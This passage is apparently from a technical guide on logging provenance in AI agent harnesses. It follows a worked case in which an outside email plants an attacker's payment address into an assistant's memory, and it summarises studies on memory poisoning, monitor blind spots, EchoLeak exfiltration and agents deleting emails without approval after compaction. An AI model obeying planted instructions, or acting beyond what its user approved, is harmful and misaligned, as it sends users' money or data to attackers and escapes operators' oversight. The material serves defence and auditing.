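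Scope specifies whether the entry can later be loaded by u17 alone, by everyone in tenant T1, or only within one session. The principal doesn't determine the scope, since a write on u17's authority into T1's shared memory would also expose u17's colleagues to the attacker's address.

### How extraction drops the source

The extraction step can turn "an email says that invoices go to a new address" into "invoices go to a new address", which keeps the claim but drops the words that limited its use. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. The paper calls the step consolidation, although its experiments tested extraction from conversations, not the merging of stored entries.

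One study used 350 pairs of conversations built from 50 customer-service dialogues. In one version of each pair, the user states a fact or preference directly. In the other, the same claim comes from a source that can't authorise its later use, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then extracted memories under seven sets of writing instructions, five of them adapted from real memory systems.

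In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim from an unauthorised source became an entry with more authority than its source allowed. The exception stored none of the 350 claims. The count says little about frequency, since one case in 350 is enough, but the averages are more informative:

- 74.0 percent of the unauthorised claims never reached memory
- 17.8 percent reached it with too much authority
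- 8.2 percent reached it with their limits intact

About two thirds of the claims that got through had therefore lost their limits. A language model judged these outcomes. The test used the systems' instructions in a common interface, not the products themselves.

Better instructions help only partly. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and required the model to keep it, the share with too much authority rose from 21.6 to 55.8 percent. When they also told the model to keep who made the claim and any endorsement of it, the share fell to 9.9 percent.

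How a memory entry affects later actions depends on what accompanies it. In a separate test, seven models received a prewritten entry and a task that required it. An action was permitted only if the user had supplied the claim in the entry.

| What the acting model received | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Entry whose text names its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
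| Entry without its source, plus a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Entry whose text names its source, plus a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| Entry with the lowest label found anywhere in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When the source was not given, the models treated both versions alike. Labeling the source separately helped far more than mentioning it in the text, so the stored entry should have a separate field for the label.

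Because of the last row, the harness should record which segments of the conversation each fact in an entry came from. If it lists the whole conversation as the source, the lowest-label rule marks nearly every entry as outside text and memory becomes useless.

The models could also fail to follow the label. When entries had correct labels but lacked their source, GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1 percent of the forbidden actions, while each of the other six models took under 2 percent. A label that is given only to the model works like a rule in the prompt, which the model may not follow, so the harness has to check the label too.

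Zhan and colleagues then tried assigning labels automatically. A model picked the message that best supported each entry, and ordinary code labeled the entry with that message's role (user, assistant or tool). Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, while the number of permitted actions barely changed, from 139 to 140. The labels gave too much authority to about 27 of 4,453 entries (0.6 percent).

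This method would not have caught m-9, because Zhan and colleagues assume that roles are correct. The harness had marked the summary as u17's text, so the code would have derived a false label from that false role. As with other checks, the record should show whether code or a model assigned the label, and from which input.

### Background writes, merges and copies

Many harnesses also write to memory when a session ends, or run a background job that tidies the store. No user turn is in progress then, so u17 can't confirm anything. The record still needs a principal (u17, whose memory the job is changing) and a separate writer (the job, with its run identifier and code version). The harness should write "none" in the turn field. If the job proposes an entry that needs confirmation, the gate can hold it until u17's next session and log the answer as a separate event linked to the proposal.

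Memory systems need merges and updates. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which append-only memory, which keeps every entry, did worse than no memory at all once earlier facts had reversed. But an update can also erase correct information. Suppose u17 had saved the right address for invoices months earlier, and the background job replaced it with the attacker's. If the log holds only the new text, the operator can't restore the old address or see that outside text replaced something the user had said. The record of an update should point to the old version and its label, and the record of a merge should list every entry it combined. A program can then check that the label did not rise.

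Planted text can also spread to entries the attacker did not write. In the *MemoryDojo* runs above, 37 to 63 percent of the retrievals that contained planted text included a copy from a later session. Yang and colleagues excluded retrieved entries from the text they passed to the memory system, but copies could still form when an agent followed the planted instruction and the memory system saved the agent's actions.

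If the assistant emails an invoice to the attacker in s2 and then saves a memory of doing so, the new entry's direct source is the assistant's own action, so deleting m-9 would not remove it. Listing everything in the model's input as a source would reveal the connection to m-9, but it would also bring back the problem of labelling nearly everything as outside text. Wang and colleagues separate what influenced an output from what supports it, and the log can do the same. The write record lists the segments that the entry came from, and a turn identifier links to the rest of the model's input.

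### Two records of m-9

The memory service Mem0 requires eight fields in each entry of its change history, which is a fair example of what a memory library logs. For m-9 they might look like this, with identifiers, times and versions made up for the example:

| Field | Value for m-9 |
|---|---|
| id | h-310 |
| memory_id | m-9 |
| input | The text of the summary, as a message from the user |
| new_memory | "Send invoices to" the new address |
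| user_id | u17 |
| event | Add |
| created_at | 09:14:09 on the day of s1 |
| updated_at | 09:14:09 on the day of s1 |

According to the changelog, Mem0 also returns an attribution field, `attributed_to`, when software looks up an entry. If the library filled that field from the message's role, it would attribute the address to the user and repeat the harness's mistake.

Here is the record with lineage:

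| Field | Value for m-9 |
|---|---|
| Event, step, session, time | Memory write; step 7; s1; 09:14:09 |
| Previous record | Hash of the record for step 6 |
| Entry and operation | m-9, version 1; create |
| Trigger | Model proposed a save during a user session |
| Writer | Harness |
| Principal and scope | u17; u17's private memory in tenant T1 |
| Content | Hash, with a pointer to the content store |
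| Extraction | Model and prompt version |
| Direct source | seg-44, summary; hash; integrity 1 |
| Original source | seg-41, outside email; hash; integrity 0 |
| Label of the entry | Integrity 1, copied from seg-44 by labelling code, version 3 |
| Admission decision | Admitted under gate rule 12, using integrity 1 |
| User confirmation | Not required |
| Entries superseded | None |

The two source rows contradict each other, and the compaction record for seg-44 already contained this contradiction. The result "not required" comes from the wrong label, and a program that started from seg-41 would get "required".

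| Question | Library's record | Record with lineage |
|---|---|---|
| When did the address enter memory, and whose memory? | Answered | Answered |
| What text led to the entry? | Answered, from the input field | Answered, from the content store |
| Which session and step produced it? | Only by matching times against another log | s1, step 7 |
| Where did the address come from? | Wrong answer: the user | The outside email seg-41 |
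| Did the gate run, and under which rule? | No answer | Yes, rule 12 |
| Did u17 confirm the entry? | No answer | No; the gate did not ask |
| Which part of the protection failed? | No answer | The labelling of seg-44 |
| Which other entries came from the same email? | No answer | Search for seg-41 |
| Is the address genuine? | No answer | No answer |

Adding another field to the log would not answer the last question. Programmers can test code before an agent saves it, but Shah and Kathrotia note that web and office tasks rarely have such tests, so someone has to phone the supplier to check.

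Lineage also depends on keeping the sources. Shah and Kathrotia would keep every conversation turn that contributed to an entry until the entry itself is deleted. If the operator deletes the content of s1 after a week, the record still shows that m-9 came from an outside email, but nobody can check whether the email contained an attack or a legitimate change of address.

### Finding the harmful entry without lineage

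Some operators will discover the harm first and have only a store full of entries with no recorded origins. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, rank those entries by what happens when the agent repeats the harmful task without them. Suppose a request q led to a harmful output y, and let y₋ᵢ be the output when the agent repeats the request without entry mᵢ. The entry's influence score is

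CMIS(mᵢ) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful result and 0 for a harmless one. To score m-9, the operator would repeat u17's request from s2 without it, with the email tool disconnected. If the assistant no longer tried to send the invoice to the attacker, m-9 would score 1.

A separate score measures how strongly an entry contradicts others on the same subject. The final ranking scales both scores, then weights influence at 60 percent and contradiction at 40 percent.

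The method needs the original request, the harmful output, the list of retrieved entries and the store as it was at the time. If the log lacks that list, the operator can repeat the search, but the result will be the same only if the store hasn't changed or the operator can rebuild its earlier state. This is another reason to log every version and deletion.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on question answering and online shopping with three models. In the attack they used, a malicious user poisons memory through ordinary requests. Before any removal, the attack succeeded in 50 to 83 percent of cases. Removing the top-ranked entries reduced this to zero in five of the six task-model combinations and to 10 percent in the sixth, although another table in the paper lists zero for the sixth as well. Deleting the same number of entries at random made little difference.

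The zero success rates depend on combining the two scores with a 60 percent weight on influence. Using influence alone left success rates of 28 to 48 percent, and using contradiction alone left 32 to 50 percent. Lowering the weight on influence to 40 percent left 24 to 36 percent, and raising it to 80 percent left 19 to 40 percent. Tan and colleagues compared these weights on the same tasks that produced the main results, so 60 percent may not be the right weight for a different memory store.

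The method also fails when poisoned entries are common. In question answering, the attack success rate after removal was zero when 20 percent of the store was poisoned, but 40 to 70 percent when a quarter was. In shopping, the rate rose from zero when 15 percent was poisoned to at least 80 percent when 24 percent was. Poisoned entries that agree with each other no longer look contradictory, and removing one leaves others to cause the same harm. A single email could create this problem through the kind of copies that *MemoryDojo* found. If lineage is recorded, the operator of the email assistant can search for every entry made from seg-41 and follow the turn identifiers to find entries that the assistant wrote while m-9 was in its input.

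## Recording retrievals

In session s2, u17 asks the assistant to send an invoice, and the harness looks for stored information that might help. The operator can connect m-9 with tool call c-5 only if a record shows that m-9 was in the model's input when the model requested the call.

### From query to input

A retrieval starts with a query, which the user may type, the model may send through a search tool, or the harness may build from the user's message. The harness searches one or more indexes (searchable copies of a collection) and gets back a list of candidates. An access filter removes those the principal may not read. A ranking step picks the best matches from the rest, and the harness copies as many of them as will fit into the model's input.

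In s2 the harness turns u17's message into the query "address for invoices". It searches u17's memory and a document index that all tenants share, so only the filter stops T1's users from retrieving other customers' files. Suppose the search finds 12 candidates. The filter blocks document d-7, which belongs to tenant T2, and ranking drops eight others. The remaining three, m-9, d-2 and d-5, reach the input.

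A developer who wants to reproduce the answer needs only those three, so a trace may contain nothing else. But the same three would also reach the input if the filter had failed:

| What happened to d-7 | Log of the input only | Log of every candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The filter refused it | m-9, d-2, d-5 | d-7: refused |
| The filter didn't run, and ranking dropped it | m-9, d-2, d-5 | d-7: not evaluated |
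| The filter allowed it by mistake, and ranking dropped it | m-9, d-2, d-5 | d-7: allowed, tenant T2 |

In the last two rows, u17 would have seen T2's document if it had matched the query more closely. Logging every candidate lets the operator find the fault before a user sees another tenant's document. The log should also record the version of the access policy, because permissions change and an investigator needs to know whether the filter failed to apply a correct rule or applied an incorrect one. The operator can detect the mismatch between u17's tenant and d-7's without reading either customer's documents, so it is suitable for an alarm.

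Some search engines apply the filter during the search itself, so d-7 never appears among the candidates and the harness has no refusals to list. The harness can still log the filter condition it sent and the tenant of every result. The operator can also plant a test document that matches common queries but that u17 may not read, and check that u17's searches never return it.

If a log records only document names, an investigator can't tell what the assistant read, because the documents may have changed since. An attacker who can edit a shared file could insert a false address, wait for the assistant to read it, and then restore the old text. An investigator who opened the file a day later would find nothing wrong. Comparing the file with a logged hash of the retrieved version reveals the change, and the investigator can get the retrieved text from the content store. The hash has to cover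 the passage that the harness copied, since an index can still contain old text after someone has edited the document. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, also records content hashes for retrieved sources, along with the policy version behind each decision.

### The record for m-9 in session s2

One part of the record describes the search. The values here are again made up for the example.

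| Field | Value for the search |
|---|---|
| Event, step, session, time | Retrieval; step 2; s2; 10:01:48 |
| Previous record | Hash of the record for step 1 |
| Principal | u17, tenant T1 |
| Cause | Automatic search by the harness after a user message |
| Query | Hash, with a pointer to the content store; built from seg-95, u17's message |
| Indexes | u17's memory, snapshot 212; shared documents, version 88 |
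| Access filter | Ran under policy version 31 |
| Permitted candidates | 11, of which ranking dropped 8 and 3 reached the input |
| Refused candidates | Pointer to a restricted record |

The other part has one entry for each permitted candidate, including the eight that ranking dropped. The entry for m-9 looks like this:

| Field | Value for m-9 |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | m-9, version 1; hash of its text |
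| Write record | s1, step 7 |
| Tenant and scope | T1; u17's private memory |
| Permission decision | Allowed |
| Integrity label | 1, as stored |
| Score and rank | 0.88; first |
| Reached the input | Yes, as segment seg-97 in turn t-31 |

The log needs to record the sources that led to each query because an attacker's email can prompt the model to search for something the user never mentioned, such as passwords. Scores and ranks can help detect planted text, since an entry that comes first for many unrelated queries may contain text that someone wrote to match them. The log also needs to record whether each item reached the model's input. This can't be inferred from the rank, because a highly ranked item may be too long for the space left.

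The filter correctly allowed m-9, because u17 may read u17's own memory, but the assistant still received the attacker's address. Shah and Kathrotia list a second control for this point, a policy that the harness applies to the stored labels of recalled memories. That policy would also allow m-9, because m-9 carries the false label 1. If the harness instead followed the pointer to the write record, it would reach seg-41 with its label 0 and could ask u17 before using the address.

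### Logging a refused document

A log of refusals can leak what the filter protected. Suppose the entry for d-7 contains its title, which names one of T2's suppliers, and T1's administrator can read T1's logs. The administrator then learns who supplies T2, even though the filter withheld the document. The same leak can happen within one company when an employee's search matches a confidential file about planned redundancies.

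The harness can put refusals in a record that only investigators may open. It should write the pointer to that record after every search, even when the filter refused nothing, because a pointer that appeared only after a refusal would reveal the refusal. The number of refusals should also go in that record, because a user who could see it could learn which words occur in hidden files by trying different queries.

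The restricted record can conceal the documents' identities from analysts who don't need them. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing sensitive identifiers as keyed hashes (HMACs). An ordinary hash protects a predictable identifier poorly, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the results. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so a reader without the key can't test guesses. As long as the key stays the same, a document gets the same value each time, so an analyst can tell that someone has searched for one document forty times, but not which document it is. Content hashes of short texts need a key too, because short texts can also be guessed.

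The harness must also keep the refusal out of the model's input. Otherwise, the model's output may reveal to the user that the harness withheld a document.

Microsoft documents a more open format for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. For each file or message that Copilot accesses, the audit record has fields for an identifier, name, address, sensitivity label, type of access and success or failure. Another field flags a suspected prompt injection in the file or message. If a policy blocked the access, the record can identify the policy. This detail helps an administrator who may see every file in the company, but other readers of the log could learn about files they can't open. The listed fields don't include a version or a content hash, so if a file was edited later, an investigator would have to match the time of access against the file's own history to find the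 version Copilot accessed.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

According to Microsoft's documentation, these records include references to the files that Copilot accessed. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who was testing the log for a product at the security company Pistachio, found that these references were sometimes missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that an ordinary request to summarise a file left a trace of the access, but a request for a summary without a link to the file did not. Korman first came across the gap by accident, so honest users could have caused it too.

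Accounts differ on what the log contained. Pistachio calls the log empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that Copilot produced an audit event, but without the name of the file. An event with an empty list of files would fit all three descriptions reasonably well, and an operator who only counted events would not have noticed the omission. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024) reports that the same list had been empty in Copilot's early audit events.

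Korman reported the problem on 4 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. Microsoft later told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to or citing it, and the audit record listed the files. Microsoft did not assign a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability, and told Korman it had no plans to disclose the problem.

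Korman disputes that decision. Microsoft first told him that it assigns CVE numbers when customers have to act, and then that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Pistachio accepts that the second reason matches Microsoft's policy but considers the policy wrong. All three accounts of the episode rely on Korman for Microsoft's position. None gives a count of missing log entries, though Pistachio thinks that any organisation with Copilot licences probably had an incorrect log. According to heise online, Michael Bargury, another security specialist, had described the problem at a conference in August 2024.

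Copilot can open only files that the signed-in user may read, so the failure was in logging, not access control. None of the accounts explains the cause, but the trigger suggests that the software built its list of files from the links in the answer. A harness that records each file when fetching it avoids this problem.

Operators should repeat such a test after every update. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents had failed to log four kinds of administrative action. Microsoft fixed the logging by October 2025, but logging for two of the four was unreliable again in March 2026.

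### What a monitor of tool calls can detect

An operator may also have no retrieval records, only a log of the tool calls that the model requested. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, examined what a monitor can learn from such a log. The log records a memory retrieval when the model makes it with a tool call, but not when the harness searches memory by itself and adds the result to the input, as in s2. A monitor of the email assistant's tool calls would therefore see c-5 but no record of m-9.

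Leong puts this as a condition on the routes by which planted text can travel from storage to a harmful action. The log covers the attack if

for every path p from the planted text to the action, there is a retrieval r on p with observable(r) = 1,

where observable(r) is 1 if the retrieval produces a logged tool call. A single unlogged route breaks the guarantee, because an attacker can use that one.

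The experiments used planted text to try to make an agent send information to an attacker's address. When the agent could get the address only through a logged memory tool, all 289 successful attacks, across four models and 87 distinct scenarios, had a logged retrieval before the harmful action. Leong concedes that this is close to true by definition, since the agent can't use an address it hasn't retrieved.

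The number 289 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because repeated runs of one scenario tend to behave alike. If n independent scenarios produce no exception, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the rate of exceptions is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

Getting this below 10 percent takes 35 scenarios. The largest of Leong's eight separate tests had 33 scenarios with successful attacks, so none met the 10 percent target Leong had set in advance.

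Leong then removed the memory tools and let the harness insert the search results, so the tool log could not contain any memory retrievals. The attacks still succeeded in 33 of 40 runs with GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 with GPT-4o. Logged writes sometimes help detect attacks. In another test, agents that had received the planted text through their input often saved something to memory before sending. A rule that looked for a save followed by a send caught 24 of 28 such attacks, but it also flagged 22 of 33 harmless sends.

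The detector that Leong found unusable on its own raises an alarm whenever an agent retrieves a memory and then sends an email. In sessions containing planted text, it flagged 1,879 of 1,919 in which the attack succeeded and only 40 of 601 in which it failed. But people often ask assistants to look something up and send it to someone, so the detector also flags many harmless sessions, between 24.7 and 57.6 percent of them in a test of 13 models.

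If 100 of 10,000 sessions contained an attack, the rule would catch about 98 attacks and raise about 2,445 false alarms even at the lowest of those false-alarm rates, so roughly one alarm in 26 would be real. Checking for unfamiliar recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and requiring both conditions still flagged 45 percent.

A trained classifier with 19 features did no better than a lookup table, because the 2,520 sessions contained only 22 different combinations of feature values. Leong withdrew a recommendation, made in an earlier version of the study, to use the detector as a first filter. The study is a single-author preprint, and its tests of two other attack families covered too few distinct scenarios to confirm the result.

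This blind spot is specific to logs of tool calls. If the harness records its own retrievals as separate events, m-9 becomes visible. OpenTelemetry already has an operation type for these events. The record of m-9 also includes a link to the origin of the text, which Leong's detector lacked. An operator can therefore check whether a payment address came from outside text, instead of treating every lookup before an email as suspicious.

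### Whether a retrieved item influenced the answer

The order of two events is weak evidence that one caused the other. In 12 of 40 successful attacks in one of Leong's tests, the agent looked up stored facts before sending the email. Nearly all of these lookups were for unrelated facts, and the attacker's address had reached the agent by another route. An investigator with only the tool log could easily have blamed the wrong memory.

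*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, observes that without a record of where information came from, an auditor has to guess which retrieved item caused an action. The retrieval record narrows the guess by establishing that version 1 of m-9 was in the input of turn t-31. If the record of c-5 lists the same turn, and the recipient is the address in m-9, the operator can search the other segments of that input for the address. If only m-9 contains it, the model almost certainly copied it from there. If d-2 also contains it, the log can't show which one the model used.

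This reasoning depends on an exact match. Suppose m-9 had stated that u17 dislikes confirmation questions, and the assistant then skipped a confirmation question. Nothing in c-5 would match the text of m-9, so the log would show only that the model had received m-9. The operator could repeat the turn without m-9, as Tan and colleagues do to score memory entries. Because a model may answer differently each time, the comparison needs several runs with m-9 and several without it. The harness must also be able to rebuild the complete input from the log and the content store, with every segment in its original version and order.

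An item that never reached the input can usually be ruled out as an influence on the output, although text left in a model server's cache is an exception. Proof that an item influenced the output would not show that the address is genuine.

Whether an item reached the model's input can also matter in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros warns that opponents could demand every file that Copilot opened for a user, however briefly, because the audit log lists it. If the log also recorded whether each file reached the input, the company could at least distinguish the files that the model received from those that Copilot only opened.

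## Recording turns and tool calls

The retrieval record shows that m-9 was in the input of turn t-31, and the model generated the request for tool call c-5 in the same turn. To explain the call, an investigator also needs the rest of that input and a record of every step between the request and the mail server.

### The input manifest

The input manifest is an ordered list of the segments that the harness sent to the model in one turn. Each entry has an identifier, a role, a hash and the labels, while the text stays in the content store. With made-up values, and leaving out the hashes and confidentiality labels, the list for t-31 could look like this:

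| Position | Segment | Content | Role | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seg-90 | System prompt | System | 2 |
| 2 | seg-95 | u17's message | User | 1 |
| 3 | seg-96 | Heading that the harness puts above stored information | User | 2 |
| 4 | seg-97 | Memory entry m-9 | User | 1 |
| 5 | seg-98 | Document d-2 | User | 1 |
| 6 | seg-99 | Document d-5 | User | 1 |

The manifest also contains the exact model version and settings, a hash of the tool definitions, a hash of each rule file, and the version of the code that joins the segments. It must record both role and label because the two can conflict. A role is the slot where the harness places text for the model. If a harness loads memory into the system prompt, an attacker's sentence in that memory gets the same role as the operator's instructions.

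To rebuild the input, an investigator fetches each text from the content store, checks it against its hash, and joins the texts in the listed order with the same version of the joining code that the harness used. The harness should also have logged a hash of the complete request. If the rebuilt input has the same hash, it is the input that the model received. If the hashes differ, the harness may have added text without listing it, or the investigator may have used the wrong version of the joining code.

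A harness that logs only the changes since the previous turn saves space, but a single lost record makes every later input in that session impossible to rebuild. Logging the full input every twenty turns or so limits how many inputs are lost. Shah and Kathrotia point out that screenshots need more care than command output, because the harness can't recapture an earlier state of a changing screen. The model may give a different answer even when the input is rebuilt perfectly, so the harness has to log the original output too.

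The hashes of tool definitions matter because a tool can change after a user has approved it. Microsoft (2025) warns that the changed tool could do things it never declared, such as sending data out. For rule files, Shah and Kathrotia would also log which written rules have a matching control, so an investigator can tell which rules the harness enforced at the time.

An outdated policy can cause harm without an attacker. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. An outdated policy in the document store made the agents demand extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. An internal audit, not adversarial testing, found the problem. With a manifest for every turn, an operator could list the decisions for which the model had received the outdated policy.

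### What compaction removes

After compaction, the manifest lists one summary in place of many earlier segments. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems now compact well before the input limit because models perform worse as their input grows. An agent may continue its task after compaction without visible trouble. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that an agent can recover its progress by re-reading its files, but a rule the user stated in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

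Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an email agent. They asked it to suggest messages for deletion and told it not to delete any until they approved. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

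The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent then deleted emails without approval in 2 of those 25 (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). When the researchers repeated the constraint after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

The 17 percent figure that Shah and Kathrotia cite comes from ConPACT, the larger test in the same paper. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints, such as showing a draft before sending an email, and inserted them one at a time into long histories of chat, tool use and web research. They then ran compactors on each history and used a language model to judge whether the constraint was still present. On average, the compactors kept 17 percent of the constraints.

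That average combines very different results. Two methods that don't summarize with an LLM kept none of the constraints, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 percent depending on the test. Elsewhere the paper gives averages of 11.6, 5.4 and 1.1 percent for the three kinds of history, so GPT-5.4-mini's better results probably raise the overall figure. The researchers also built many of the histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, and usually put the constraint in the first message, where compactors lost it most often. No compactor kept more than 28.6 percent in a test that avoids these problems by using 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

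*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening a history from the effect of losing a constraint. Five models received either the full history, a summary with the limits on their authority, or a summary without those limits. No model exceeded its authority in the first two conditions, and all five did so substantially more often in the third. The 13 sessions with deletions after a repeated constraint show that this result doesn't hold for every model and task. Both experiments still suggest that a missing constraint is the main danger, and the harness can check for that. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that causes this loss deliberately, using planted text to bias the compactor towards deleting a legitimate constraint.

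The harness should therefore record the following for every compaction:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Segments in order, with hashes and labels; pointer to the full transcript | Summary's hash, lineage and label |
| User's constraints | Identifier, wording and source segment of each | Kept, changed or missing |
| Exact details, such as invoice numbers | List of details | Those missing from the summary |
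| Process | Trigger; compacting model and prompt version | Checks with their prompts and outputs; whether the harness accepted, repaired or blocked the summary |

The list of constraints must come from a source other than the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list, which the harness appended to each summary. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the constraints, and models then followed the constraint in 93 to 96 percent of test questions. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, an attacker's email can't add entries to the list. If u17 withdraws a constraint, the harness should log the withdrawal as a separate event. Otherwise, a later summary that correctly omits the constraint would look faulty.

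A constraint that remains in the prompt is still only an instruction to the model. If the user writes "show me the draft before sending anything" in u17, the harness can enforce this more reliably by requiring approval for the email tool for the rest of the session.

### The record of c-5

A tool call passes through five stages: the model proposes it, the harness checks it against a policy, the user approves it if necessary, the harness executes it, and the tool returns a result. Each stage needs a separate record because a call can stop at any of them. A refused call never executes, and a call that times out may have taken effect without returning a result.

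Assume that the operator has put a check in front of the email tool. Rule 7 requires u17's approval if the recipient's address comes from outside text. The records for c-5 would then contain these values, again made up for the example:

| Stage | Field | Value for c-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Step, session, time | Step 4; s2; 10:01:58 |
| Proposal | Turn and tool | t-31; email tool, with the hash of its definition |
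| Proposal | Principal | u17, tenant T1 |
| Proposal | Recipient | Hash and pointer; copied from seg-97 (m-9), integrity 1; original source seg-41, integrity 0 |
| Proposal | Attachment | Hash and pointer; from seg-95, integrity 1 |
| Proposal | Message text | Hash and pointer; written by the model from the input of t-31 |
| Policy check | Rule and type | Rule 7, version 3; deterministic |
| Policy check | Label used for the recipient | Integrity 1 |
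| Policy check | Verdict | Allowed without approval |
| Approval | Identifier | None; not required |
| Approval | Uses permitted and uses so far | Not applicable |
| Execution | Time and component | 10:02:00; harness mail client |
| Execution | Arguments sent | Same hashes as in the proposal |
| Execution | Key for recognising repeats | Unique to c-5 |
| Result | Outcome | Accepted by the mail server, with its message identifier |
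| Result | Returned text | seg-101; hash and labels |

The row for the recipient contradicts the policy check. The address came from an outside email, so rule 7 should have required approval, but the check read the label stored with m-9. The false label on seg-44 therefore disabled two controls, nine days apart. Because rule 7 was in place, c-5 counts as a second control failure.

The log has to record lineage for each argument because the arguments of one call can have different origins. u17 asked for the invoice to go out, but the attacker supplied the address, so recording a single source for the whole call would leave out one of them. The harness can find the source of an address or an account number by searching the input for the same characters. For text the model composed, it can only list the turn's input as possible sources. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks,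 which found that all of them controlled which tools an agent could use but none checked the argument values of individual calls by default.

The harness should hash the arguments again at execution. If u17 approves an email to one address and a later step changes the address, the two hashes will differ. The mail server's message identifier lets the operator compare the log with an independent list of sent messages.

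When a call requires approval, its record should state who approved it, when the approval expires, and exactly what the harness displayed. It should also state how many executions the approval permits and how many have already started.

### One approval, several emails

Many systems give the agent a single-use token after the user approves an action, but this doesn't limit how often the agent can act on the approval. Suppose u17 approves an email to a supplier, the harness sends it using token z₁, and the mail server's reply gets lost. Without confirmation that the email was sent, the agent requests another token. The token service checks that u17 approved this email and issues a new token, z₂. The supplier gets two copies, although the agent used each token only once. If the action were a payment, the user would pay twice.

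Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents ask again. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three repetitions, making 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8 percent:

| What the agent experienced | Runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| Confirmation of success got lost | 58% |
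| Call timed out | 46% |
| Result was ambiguous | 31% |
| Agent restarted or delegated the task | 24% |

With single-use tokens, the issuer created a new token for each of these proposals. The researchers made the outcome uncertain in every run, so the percentages describe what happens after such a fault, not how often users get duplicates in ordinary use.

Xu and colleagues tested three published defences that check whether an action is authorised. The defences let through only 1 to 11 percent of actions that no user had authorised, but in every test they allowed a fresh token for an approval that had already been used.

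The remedy is to count uses of the approval itself. Xu and colleagues define an approval as α = (σ, e, b), where σ identifies the action and its arguments, e is the user's confirmation, and b is the number of permitted uses. A new token leaves α unchanged. For every α, the system must ensure that

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b,

where N_issue counts the uses made available, N_admit the executions the harness lets start, and N_effect the effects in the outside world.

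In their design, a permitted use moves from issued to prepared just before the call, and to committed once the tool confirms success. The log should record each change with its time. If the reply gets lost, the use remains prepared, and a retry sends the same key as the first attempt. A service that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. This prevented duplicates in 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted processes. Duplicates still occurred when the receiving service ignored the key. An operator whose mail service ignores it can limit the number of attempts but can't guarantee that only one email goes out.

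The harness also has to detect when two proposed calls are equivalent. An agent that retries a call may write the arguments differently, for example by listing recipients in a different order. In one test, converting arguments to a standard form for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that were missed from 13.9 to 0.9 percent, and none of the 324 pairs of calls with different effects were merged by mistake.

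Counting uses doesn't help when the system wrongly treats an action as needing no approval. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, none of the 9,584 security cases led to an unsafe action when the labels were correct, but 9,020 did when the researchers marked outside text as having the user's authority. The same fault caused c-5, so the record has to show the original source of the address beside the label the check used.

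### Output that leaves without a tool call

An answer can carry data out of the system. If it contains an image's web address, the user's mail program or browser may load the image automatically, which sends any data in the address to the image's server. A log of tool calls would not record this request.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the Aim Labs security researchers' account of EchoLeak, a flaw they found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker sent an email whose instructions appeared to address its human recipient. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model then placed sensitive details in the address of an image, and the employee's browser loaded the image without a click.

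Several protections should have stopped this. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email because of its wording. A filter that removed outside links from answers didn't recognise one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. Operators should expect a classifier to miss some attacks. The link filter and the domain list were deterministic and let through what they were meant to block, so they are the control failures.

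According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected, without saying which records it had checked. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10, in its entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

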